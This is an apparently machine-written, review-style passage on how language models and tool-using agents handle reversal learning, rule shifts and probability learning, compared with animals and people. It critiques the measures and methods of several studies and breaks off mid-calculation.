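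### Measures

Let a_t be the agent's choice on trial t and r_t the outcome, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Then

win-stay = P(a_t = a_{t−1} | r_{t−1} = 1)

lose-shift = P(a_t ≠ a_{t−1} | r_{t−1} = 0).

The win-stay and lose-shift rates have to be read together. An agent that flips a coin on every trial has a rate of 0.5 for both, and its lose-shift rate alone might look like healthy sensitivity to losses.

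Perseveration length, L, is the number of times in a row that the agent picks the formerly better option, starting with the first trial after the reversal. The count stops when the agent picks something else or when the next reversal arrives. Trials to switch can mean the trial on which the agent first picks the newly better option, which with two options is L + 1 if the agent switches before the next reversal. A stricter version counts the trials until the agent meets the criterion again. Post-reversal regret is the expected reward that the agent gives up over the first W trials after the change:

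R = Σ (p_best − p_chosen), summed over trials 1 to W,

where p_best and p_chosen are the current payoff probabilities of the better option and of the option the agent picked.

Suppose the better option changes from A to B, so that B now wins 80% of the time and A wins 20%, and the agent's next eight choices are A A A B A B B B. Its perseveration length is 3, its first switch comes on trial 4, and its regret is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 wins. The perseveration length doesn't count the return to A on trial 5. Regret does, but an agent that chose A B A B A B A B would also have a regret of 2.4, with a perseveration length of only 1. An experimenter who reports just one of these measures can easily mistake alternating between the options for persisting with the old one, or the reverse.

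### Two losses or seven

There are two standard explanations of how an agent decides to switch. In latent-state inference, it works out which of several hidden situations currently holds. Suppose again that the options pay 80% and 20%, and that they have a 5% chance of swapping after each trial. The agent holds a belief b, the probability that A is now the better option. If it picks A and loses, Bayes' rule gives

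b′ = 0.2b / (0.2b + 0.8(1 − b)),

because a loss on A has a 20% chance if A is the better option and an 80% chance if B is. The agent then allows for a possible swap before the next trial:

b_next = 0.95b′ + 0.05(1 − b′).

If an agent starts 95% sure that A is the better option, its confidence falls to about 79% after one loss and 49% after two in a row. B is then slightly more likely to be better, so the agent switches.

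The alternative is incremental value learning, the rule that could explain the earlier switch between parts catalogues. If A has a stored value of 0.8, B has a value of 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.2, each loss removes a fifth of A's value. A's value is 0.21 after six losses, still just above B's, and 0.17 after the seventh, so the agent switches after seven losses. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's value falls to 0.4, then to 0.2, which ties with B's, and then to 0.1, so the agent switches after three losses. With a rate of 0.6, it switches after two, as the Bayesian agent does.

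A value learner can also switch faster without a higher learning rate. Suppose that whenever A loses, the agent also raises B's value as if B had won. With a rate of 0.2, the values of A and B are 0.51 and 0.49 after two losses and 0.41 and 0.59 after three, so the agent switches after three losses instead of seven. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* found that the best-fitting models of people's choices in a reversal task included an update of this kind, and notes that it makes behaviour adapt quickly to a change, much as Bayesian inference does. Switching speed therefore cannot show whether an agent is inferring that the better option has changed.

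The effect of earlier wins is a better clue. The Bayesian agent's confidence at the start of a trial can never exceed 95%, however long its winning streak, because the options may have just swapped. A slow value learner's preference for an option grows with every win. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) used this difference to design a test in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*. Mice poked their noses into one of two ports for water, only one of which could deliver it at any time. One reward was therefore enough to identify the right port, and further rewards added no information.

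A value learner with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with a value estimate of 0.2 for a port and leaves when the estimate falls below 0.2. After one reward it leaves on the third consecutive failure, and after ten rewards on the seventh. An agent that infers the hidden state would leave after the same number of failures whether it had received one reward or ten. Early in training, the 18 mice tolerated more failures the more rewards they had received, but by days 10 to 12 this relationship had disappeared. People reached the same strategy more than ten times faster. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the number of failures the mice tolerated again depended on the number of rewards.

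A fast value learner could pass this test too. With a learning rate of 0.6, the learner in the example leaves on the second failure whether it has had one reward or ten. The test works better when a sensible agent has to wait through many failures, because a simple value learner waits that long only if its learning rate is low, and then earlier outcomes still affect its choices. Vertechi and colleagues ran such a version with mice, in which the active port gave a reward only 30% of the time, and looked at visits with a single reward. A value learner would leave sooner after the reward if it had met many failures before it. The mice did not leave sooner, as if the reward had reset their count of failures. An experimenter could give an AI agent the same test by adding a penalty for changing options.

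An agent may also use both value learning and inference. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that macaques in reversal tasks track changes in the hidden state as well as the values of their choices. Evidence that an agent has learned values therefore doesn't rule out that it also infers the hidden state.

### How training sets the point of switching

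An agent's reluctance to switch may come from its training. This is hard to study in commercial language models because outsiders don't know how often the training data showed someone abandoning a familiar method at the right time. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing all the training data themselves. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which a player had to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A familiar tool, the key, normally worked 80% of the time, but in a few games it never worked and a hammer did.

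If 5% of chests need the hammer, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a chest is one of them at 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. The player in the training games switched with exactly these probabilities. The trained models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. They also switched more readily for obstacles whose rules changed more often. The models therefore respond to the right evidence in the right amounts, but their choices alone don't show that they apply Bayes' rule themselves, because they learned by imitating a player that did.

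Reinforcement learning then made the models more decisive. Switching from the key to the hammer was the better choice once the probability that the rule had changed passed about 44%, so it was a mistake after one failure and correct after two. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. When the training games rarely showed a timely switch, however, reinforcement learning made the models less likely to switch. In corpora where timely switches made up at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch with the original amount of training. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch.

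In a given run, the model usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". These models have about ten million parameters and a tiny vocabulary, so the numbers do not apply to large models. The experiment does show how reward for success can produce an agent that perseverates.

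### Language models that rarely react to losses

Large language models can look rigid even when the odds never change. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets for 100 trials, with 200 runs per condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, at least 90% of the runs at the lowest temperature chose one planet at least 80% of the time. Different runs settled on different planets, so the choices looked fairly even when averaged over runs. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models again hardly ever switched after a loss.

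Neither condition shows that this rigidity is a fault. With equal odds, it does not lower the expected score. With unequal odds, it is nearly the best policy, since an agent that never left the better planet would win 75 times in 100, and the models at low temperature won about 73 or 74. The better planet was always X, which the models almost always tried first. Adding randomness did not make the models flexible either. At a temperature of 2, Gemini switched after 51% of losses but also after 32% of wins, and its score fell to about 50.

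The same researchers, Wang, Ward and Zhang, then tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a task in which the odds changed (*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, April 2026). On each of 250 trials, the model chose planet E or planet V and won or lost 100 gold coins. The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes, warned that the better planet might change several times, and required a one-letter answer. Each model completed 200 runs on each of two schedules.

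The task had three hidden states that determined how often planets E and V won. In the first, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In the second, both won 50% of the time, and in the third, E won 20% and V 80%. A state ended when at least seven of the last ten choices matched a target planet, or after 16 trials at the latest. The target was the better planet or, in the 50:50 state, the planet that had been worse in the preceding state. On the "fixed" schedule, the states followed a set cycle. On the "random" schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two.

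| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 0.035 | 19.63 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 0.038 | 27.39 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 0.235 | 7.24 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 0.210 | 10.05 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 0.241 | 7.34 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 0.209 | 10.90 | 369 | 131 |
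| People | – | 0.495 | 2.87 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated a choice after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a loss (lose-shift) much less often than people did. The researchers checked labels and order in separate runs and found similar learning curves. Lose-shift is the most trustworthy result because they calculated it only from pairs of trials within the same state. Switching less is not necessarily worse. The Bayesian agent above does not switch after a first loss, and Gemini-3-Flash had slightly lower regret than people on the random schedule, even though its lose-shift rate was less than half theirs.

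The way participants were selected also weakens the comparison with people. The human data appear to come from Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, who used the same states, switching rule and number of trials. They paid participants according to their winnings and excluded anyone who chose the better option on less than 55% of the trials that had one. Wang and colleagues did not filter the models this way. An agent choosing at random wins 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances of winning add up to 100% in every state. DeepSeek on both schedules and GPT-5.2 on the fixed one won less than that, so on average they chose the better planet less than half the time, and people who played like that would have been excluded from the human average.

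DeepSeek's 84 wins are also fewer than the roughly 100 to 115 an agent would get by choosing the same planet on all 250 trials of the fixed schedule. Never switching therefore cannot explain the score, and DeepSeek must have chosen the wrong planet more often than an agent that never switched. This could happen if it switched so late that the odds were about to change back, but checking this would require data on its individual choices.

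### A count that runs past the next change

Wang and colleagues commented most on the finding that perseveration rose on the random schedule while regret fell. They interpreted it as a sign that models stick more firmly to their choices when outcomes are unpredictable, but the way they measured perseveration undermines this interpretation.

DeepSeek's average perseveration was 19.6 trials on one schedule and 27.4 on the other, even though no state could last more than 16 trials. This is possible because the measure counts choices of the previously better planet until the model first picks the other one, and the count doesn't stop when the state ends. A count that begins after one change can therefore continue through the next, when the previously better planet may be the better one again.

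The random schedule adds a second problem. The researchers scored only states in which one planet was better, and compared each with the previous such state. The better planet always differs between the two on the fixed schedule, but not on the random one. There, a state in which E is better leads to the 50:50 state half the time, and half of those 50:50 states lead straight back to the state in which E is better. So in a quarter of the scored states, the "previously better" planet is also the better one now, and every correct choice counts as perseveration.

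An agent that always needs five trials to leave the old planet after a real change, and then chooses correctly, has an average perseveration of 5 on the fixed schedule. Each wrong choice costs 60 coins on the study's scale, so its regret is 300. On the random schedule, three quarters of the scored states give the same results as on the fixed schedule. In the remaining quarter, the agent is already on the better planet and has no regret. It stays there for at least seven trials until the state ends, then for five more before it reacts to the next change, so its perseveration is at least 12. Its average perseveration therefore rises to at least 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.75, while its regret falls to 0.75 × 300 = 225.

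That is a 35% rise in perseveration and a 25% fall in regret, although the agent behaves identically on both schedules. Perseveration rose by 39% and regret fell by 21% for Gemini-3-Flash, and the changes for GPT-5.2 were 49% and 20%. The measure could have produced the whole pattern, including the higher number of wins, because it is easy to do well in a state that needs no adjustment. These averages are therefore not evidence that random changes make language models perseverate more, although that may still be true. A recount that includes only states in which the better planet actually changed, and stops each count when the state ends, could settle the question.

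The ranking of the models on the fixed schedule is more reliable, because every scored change there was real. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing the old planet much longer than the other two. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 took three to seven trials to pick the new planet, while people typically took one.

### Feedback on one word, choices about another

A stronger test checks whether feedback about one thing changes choices about another. Zeng and Wang published such a test in June 2026, in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. An agent sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The task has two hidden contexts. Every 15 to 32 trials, the context changes without warning and the correct answers to all four words flip.

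Suppose "baf" is the first word after a change, and the agent gives the old answer and gets it wrong. The next word is "teq". An agent that stores a separate value for each answer to each word will also give the old answer to "teq", however high its learning rate, because it has had no feedback on that word since the change. An agent that has inferred a change of context will give the new answer. The response to "teq" therefore tests whether a rule governs choices on untried cases, which the speed of a reversal cannot do.

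Zeng and Wang tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. They classed a session as showing inference if the agent was right significantly more often than chance on the first new word after the initial error. About 16% of the open-weight models' sessions passed. Larger models passed more often, and the proprietary models generally did better than the open ones, though there were only 27 proprietary sessions. People passed more often than the models.

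In sessions that passed, accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a change. On the second trial, it rose to over 90% in people and about 80% in the models. Zeng and Wang see this as a way of adapting that people and models share. But a session passed only if its choices on that second trial were accurate, so the selection partly explains the sudden rise.

The classification is also strict. A session with 12 changes of context passes only if the agent gets at least 10 of the 12 critical trials right. An agent with an 80% chance of being right on each critical trial would fail about 44% of such sessions. The agent also cannot know before the first few changes that all the answers flip together, but those changes still count. The 16% is therefore better read as the share of sessions with very consistent inference.

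The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the study dropped 17 of 58 human sessions for having overall accuracy below 80%, while models only had to perform above chance just before each change. Someone who relearned each word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials, so they would score about 83% even with no other mistakes. The cut-off therefore tended to remove people who did not infer the context.

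The open-weight models also had a slightly different task because, according to the study's methods, their prompts showed the correct answer to each earlier trial instead of the model's own answer. After a change, a person saw that their answer had earned nothing, while the model saw a line pairing the word with the opposite answer and a reward. With two possible answers, the information is equivalent, but the model was learning from examples instead of its own failures. The result is therefore good evidence about how a model infers from a changed example, but weaker evidence about how it responds when its own answer earns nothing.

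An agent could also pass by reversing all its answers after any surprise, without representing two contexts. The experiment can't rule this out because all four words always flipped and the feedback was never wrong. An experimenter could rule it out by sometimes flipping only two words or occasionally withholding the reward for a correct answer.

Zeng and Wang also recorded the open models' internal activity just before each answer. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current context from this activity on trials with two of the words, then tested it on trials with the other two. If the classifier still works, the network represents the context similarly whatever the word. Its accuracy was 85% in sessions that passed the behavioural test and 75% in those that did not. The networks represented the words themselves almost perfectly in both kinds of session.

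However, a related analysis could identify the context before the next word appeared about 90% of the time in sessions that failed, compared with 93% in those that passed. Most of those trials came well after a change, when the history made the context fairly obvious. Even so, a network can evidently contain information about the context without using it to choose, so a successful classifier cannot replace the behavioural test.

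The researchers also trained the networks further on sequences from the task, which raised the share of passing sessions from 16% to 76%. This shows that the networks can learn the task, but reveals little about what they did before it. When the researchers instead trained the networks only to represent the context, the answer and the outcome in a more regular way, the share rose to 43%. The improvement was large when this training targeted the middle or upper layers, and small and statistically insignificant when it targeted the lower ones. This supports a causal role for the internal pattern. But calculating how regular the pattern was required labels for the hidden context, so the training may have helped partly by teaching the networks to represent the context at all.

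### Reversals that an agent could predict

If the options swap on a regular timetable, an agent can learn to predict each swap instead of only reacting to it. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. One option always gave a reward and the other never did. They swapped every two trials for 20 blocks, and no model learned the pattern.

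Most of the agents repeated a choice after a win and changed it after a loss. On this schedule, an agent that always does this loses the first trial of a block, switches, wins the second, stays, and loses again because the options have just swapped. It would score perfectly on both win-stay and lose-shift but win only half the time, no more often than by choosing at random. An incremental value learner does no better, since both options are rewarded equally often in the long run. To win consistently, an agent has to learn when the options swap.

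The benchmark also included an ordinary probabilistic task with one reversal halfway through. Most models adapted to it, although the lowest scorers stuck with their original choice. A model can therefore adjust to a single reversal without learning a regular pattern of reversals. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure on regular reversals may not hold for current models. The test would be easy to repeat with them, and four-trial blocks or irregular but repeating blocks would make it harder to solve by recalling a familiar sequence.

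### Newer models and written reasoning

There seem to be no published reversal results for the leading models released in the second half of 2026. Existing results also don't establish how much reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues allowed only one letter per answer, and Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments showed that such limits can sharply reduce exploration. Li and colleagues compared direct answers with free and step-by-step responses. They found that the format made little difference on the ordinary reversal task and that no format led to success on the task with regular reversals.

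Related tasks give more reason to expect an effect. *DERELAB* (2026) measured confirmation bias, here a tendency to update too little when new evidence contradicts an earlier conclusion. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and Qwen3-32B showed less of it with extended thinking. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to track a state that changed as they acted. Reasoning afresh at each step prevented far more errors than keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. Notes from earlier steps helped an agent that did not reason, but they went out of date when the state changed. In a reversal task, a retained note such as "E is the better planet" could also go out of date and cause perseveration.

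Models of the same generation can also err in different directions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* included a test in which participants could abandon their current goal for a better offer. The average persistence bias was 3.17 in people, 4.55 in GPT-5 and 2.49 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once in a run. The offers were visible, so the models did not have to discover a change from losses.

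A direct test of reasoning would run the same model on the same reversal schedule under three conditions: one-letter answers, reasoning that the harness deletes after each trial, and reasoning that it keeps. If the model adjusts quickly only when the harness deletes old reasoning, keeping that reasoning slows its adjustment. If it is slow in all three conditions, adding the nonsense words can show whether it misses the change of context or notices it but fails to apply it to other choices.

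## Rule shifts in tool-using agents

After a reversal between two options, an agent that gives up its old choice has only one alternative. In a rule shift, it has to change the feature or category it relies on. The agent can learn from an error that its old rule has stopped working, but not which of several other rules has replaced it.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have measured set-shifting with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s. The participant matches each new card to one of four cards that stay on the table, and learns only whether the match was right. *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a clinical study that used the test, lists the four cards as one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A new card with two red crosses belongs with the triangle if the rule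 is colour, with the yellow crosses if it is shape, and with the stars if it is number. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

A perseverative error is a match that follows the old rule after the change. *Plasma Phospholipid Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Associations with Neurocognition* describes the remaining errors as random responses with no clear relation to an earlier rule, but even an ideal participant makes some of them. If each rule gives a different match for every card, as with the two red crosses, the ideal participant makes one perseverative error after each change, because only that error reveals the change. The participant then tries one of the two remaining rules and is wrong half the time, which averages one perseverative error and half a non-perseverative error per change.

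Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a 64-trial card-sorting test to five models and 120 people, and told all of them that the rule could change. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched more cards correctly than people did. These four made more perseverative than non-perseverative errors, while people did the opposite. An ideal participant also makes more perseverative errors, so the models' pattern is what good performance would produce, even though it looks like rigidity. The number of perseverative errors per rule change, which is at least one, would be a better score than their share of all errors.

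*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kennedy and Nowak in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo got 25.1% of matches right after the rule switched from colour to shape. The paper attributes this to a failure to abandon the old strategy, but random choice among four cards would also give 25%. A model that kept matching strictly by colour would be right only when a card happened to match on both features, so the accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish perseveration from guessing.

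### Human-level scores under some prompts

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested three models that accept images as well as text. The models received the cards as pictures or as written descriptions, and answered either at once or after reasoning step by step. Each model completed ten runs of 64 trials per condition. The table gives the average number of categories completed, where a category is ten correct matches in a row. Thirty people averaged 4.73 categories.

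| Model | Pictures, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Pictures, reasoning | Text, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Human-level scores therefore depended on written reasoning, and for two of the models also on text descriptions. The claim that Claude surpassed people is weaker, because five categories is practically the maximum. Completing a sixth would take 65 trials, made up of 60 correct matches and one error after each of the five rule changes. Claude and the people both scored too close to the maximum for the test to rank them.

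A low perseverative-error score can also be misleading. Gemini made 1.7 perseverative errors when it saw pictures and answered directly, compared with 6.8 when it had text and could reason. But with pictures and direct answers it almost never completed a first category, so it rarely had an old rule to persist with.

The instructions also helped by naming the three possible features and ruling out combinations of them. When Hao and colleagues removed the second hint, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only to 4.7. To check for memorization, they replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, so the models were unlikely to be relying on memorized answers to the original cards, though general knowledge of card-sorting experiments could still have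 helped.

Newer models also do well on the test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best of them matched or exceeded the human range on text. Giving the 11 human participants the same written history that the models had raised their average score only from 0.78 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 means no errors, so memory explains little of the difference between people and models. Weaker models working from pictures made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they stopped following it or returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded.

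### Three groups of tools, one of which works

Sorting cards is very different from the work that agents do. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye Ziwei replaced the cards with tools. On each turn of a long session, a simulated user asks the agent to find a meeting time for some colleagues and draft a message without sending it. The agent runs in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 tools take the same inputs and visibly differ only in their names and descriptions.

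Only one of the three tool groups works at a time. Tools in that group return well-formed answers, and tools in the other two return a bare failure. Group A works from turn 1 to turn 15, and group B from turn 16 to turn 40. The tool descriptions stay the same when the working group changes.

After turn 40, the experimenter saves the session's state and resumes it three times from that point. In one branch A works again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third, the no-shift control, B keeps working. The agent has the same history at the start of each branch, so later differences must come from the tools' reliability or from random sampling. After 25 more turns, the first two branches each split again in the same way, which gives nine endpoints per run and a maximum length of 90 turns.

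The main measure is target share, s, the fraction of calls to the three groups that went to the reliable one during the window after a scheduled boundary. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares along a path:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

Task completion, F, is the fraction of turns on which the agent called at least one reliable tool, used the supporting tools it needed (such as a time-zone comparison), and avoided forbidden actions such as sending the message. Calls to unreliable groups do not reduce F. An agent that calls the reliable group and one other on every turn can therefore complete every task while its target share is 0.5. Its Φ would be 0.25 after two windows and 0.125 after three, even though its behaviour never got worse.

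This task lies between a reversal and a card-sorting shift. The agent always chooses by the same feature, group membership, and only the correct group changes. But it still has to treat the tools as members of categories, because one failure is evidence that the other four tools in the group will fail too. In one published run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called a second group A tool after the first failed, then gave up on the lookup. An experimenter could score this behaviour by counting how often the first call after a failure goes to a different group. This would be similar to the nonsense-word test, in which feedback on one word should change the answer to another.

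### Why the no-shift branch matters

Ye ran 16 sessions for each of four models, with the full set of branches in every session. The table shows target share, then task completion, for the first split.

| Model | Back to A | B keeps working | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.82 / 99% | 0.40 / 100% | 0.17 / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.53 / 75% | 0.86 / 94% | 0.40 / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 / 74% | 0.70 / 80% | 0.23 / 39% |
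| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 / 100% | 0.52 / 98% | 0.25 / 87% |

After A returned at turn 40, mimo-v2.5, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, gave A 82% of its calls, but this partly reflects an existing preference for A. On the branch in the middle column, B had been working for 25 turns and kept working after turn 40, yet the model gave B only 40% of its calls. Nothing had changed on this branch, so the model was already dividing its calls between groups and favouring A. Without this comparison, it would seem to adapt very well to A's return.

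The control cannot show where the preference came from. Perhaps mimo favoured A because A worked first and the model never fully made the earlier shift to B, or because of the names of A's tools. Counterbalancing which tools serve as A would distinguish these explanations, but Ye did this only for GPT-5.5, in four sessions. The newest group still received the lowest share in those sessions.

By contrast, the shift did lower DeepSeek's performance relative to the same control. Its share was 0.86 when B kept working, 0.53 when A returned and 0.40 when C took over. In 12 of the 16 sessions, DeepSeek had given B at least 80% of its calls over the five turns before the split. When it later missed C in those sessions, it always went back to B, which is classic perseveration. In some other sessions, it had chosen A at the start and never switched. The average share of 0.40 therefore combined sessions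 in which DeepSeek used C almost exclusively with sessions in which it hardly used C.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) argues for a different control in studies of unreliable tools, a matched condition in which the agent receives no task evidence from its tools. It found that persistently misleading results could make agents do worse than in that condition. A similar branch, with all three groups failing, would be useful here. In the DeepSeek session that stayed on A, the time-zone tool had also returned some possible meeting times, and the agent used those to draft its message. The turn counted as incomplete, but the message was plausible and the agent received no sign that it had failed, so it had little reason to look for another lookup tool.

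The failure message may also have been ambiguous. In a published session, mimo attributed the failures in its written reasoning to a lack of free morning slots. That reasoning is not evidence of what drove its choices, but it suggests testing a clearer message. Ye tried one saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and it hardly changed Φ for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek in four or five sessions each. Nobody seems to have tried it on mimo, for which it would be most informative.

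### GPT-5.5 and its extra calls

GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns after the move to C, more than any other model in the table, but made only a quarter of its calls to C. It used all three groups on about half of those turns. This pattern has at least three possible explanations.

The agent could be hedging. Tools in this session have broken before and calling a spare carries no penalty, so an agent that expects further changes might reasonably keep several groups in use.

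A second possibility is that the agent treats the groups as separate sources and consults them all to be thorough. In a cloud-storage task with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and 1.15 on average when they presented them as rival providers. The scheduling tools had neutral descriptions, so the agent may have had to guess how they were related. Cross-checking could also be sensible when tools return plausible errors. However, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the results of three kinds of tool for 14 models and found that agents often made more calls but still adopted many of the false results, including 68% of those from web search.

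The third explanation is that GPT-5.5 had not learned which group worked. High completion does not rule this out, because an agent that calls every group on every turn completes every task without learning anything. Such an agent would have a target share of about 0.33 in every branch, and GPT-5.5's share for C was lower than that. Its shares for A and B are also hard to interpret. When B kept working, the other two groups received 48% of the calls, and when A worked again, A received 52%. If most of the 48% went to A, the change in reliability altered GPT-5.5's behaviour very little.

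Deducting points for each call would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the user awards 10 points for a completed turn and deducts 3 for each lookup call. Calling all three groups then scores 1 point, and calling only the right one scores 7. A hedging agent should make fewer calls, but keep more backup calls in sessions where the reliable group changes often. A thorough agent should cut back most when the instructions also state that every working tool returns the same information. An agent that has not learned which group works might also make fewer calls, but it would be as likely to drop the reliable group as the others, so it would complete fewer turns.

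The strictest limit is one lookup call per turn. After a change, an agent that follows the feedback fails once with the old group and at most once more with the wrong alternative, so it completes at least 23 of 25 turns (92%). An agent that picks among the three groups at random completes about 33%. The experimenter should impose the same cost or limit on the no-shift branch, since either could change behaviour even when no tool stops working.

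The order of calls within a turn is another clue, and checking it requires no new sessions. If GPT-5.5 calls other groups after the reliable one has already answered, it is not searching for a working tool. If it tries the failed groups first on turn after turn and stops at the first success, it can finish the task but has not learned which group to call first. Both patterns give the same target share and completion rate.

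### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to the prompt for the agent to keep using whichever tool had succeeded most recently, move to another group as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups within a turn. The results are averages of Φ over all nine endpoints, from 16 sessions without the instruction and eight with it.

| Model | Φ without instruction | Φ with instruction |
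|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 could therefore track the reliable group and follow it through several changes. Its low score without the instruction reflected its default behaviour, and it would have been wrong to report that score as an inability to shift. The same caution applies to the card-sorting results, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from half a category to five when the prompt asked for reasoning.

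The sixfold rise in Φ exaggerates the change in behaviour, though, because most endpoints multiply three shares and the rest multiply two. An average Φ of 0.14 corresponds to a typical share of about 0.48 per window, and 0.86 to about 0.95, so GPT-5.5 roughly doubled the proportion of its calls that went to the right group. Much of this increase may have come from the request not to mix groups, since an agent that already calls the reliable tool on nearly every turn can raise its share just by dropping the others. Separate sessions with only "switch after a failure" and only "do not mix groups" would show how much each instruction contributed.

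The instruction also told the agent to use success and failure as its signals and to change groups after a failure, which it would otherwise have had to work out. GPT-5.5's 0.86 is therefore good evidence that it can carry out this strategy, but weaker evidence that it could discover it on its own.

The two models that barely improved may have been unable to follow the rule over a long session, or they may have ignored it. Mimo missed C entirely on 44% of turns with the instruction, compared with 34% without it. Reversal tasks include an ability check in which the experimenter tells the agent what has changed. The same check would show whether these models can act on such information at all.

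### How far the results go

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its main results come from one scheduling task with simulated tools. Each model has only 16 independent sessions, because the branches of a session share their early turns, so the margins of error are wide: DeepSeek's Φ after the return to A was 0.41 ± 0.16. The follow-up experiments are even smaller, and the study had no human comparison group.

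Ye reports that stronger models tend to keep calling the reliable group and add others, while weaker models tend to leave the reliable group out. Four models are too few to establish this trend, although six sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 fit it. After the reliable group changed to C, that model completed 99% of turns while making 34% of its calls to C. When the reliable group changed back to A, it made 97% of its calls to A, so it did not always make extra calls.

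A second harness, pi, gave broadly similar results in four sessions per model, and the preprint concludes that each model kept its characteristic pattern. This holds only loosely for DeepSeek, which committed to one group in both harnesses. In Hermes it had usually moved to B by turn 40, but in pi it mostly failed to make this first shift. There it gave B 20% of its calls and made no calls to B on 72% of turns.

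Failures were also completely reliable signals, since a working group never failed and a broken one never succeeded. Ye suggests making reliability probabilistic in future versions. As in a probabilistic reversal task, one failure would then not justify a switch, and an occasional call to another group would be worth making for the information it provided. Target share would also need a new benchmark, because even the best policy would send some calls to groups that usually fail.

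## Probability learning: matching, maximizing and searching for patterns

Probability learning tasks test how an agent divides its choices when no option works every time. The odds stay fixed, often for hundreds of trials.

### What matching costs

In the usual version, a ball appears on the left in 70% of trials and on the right in the other 30%, in random order. The agent wins a point whenever it predicts the side correctly. An agent that maximizes predicts left every time and wins 0.70 points per trial on average. An agent that matches predicts left on 70% of trials and right on 30%. Since it cannot know which trials will be which, it wins

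0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

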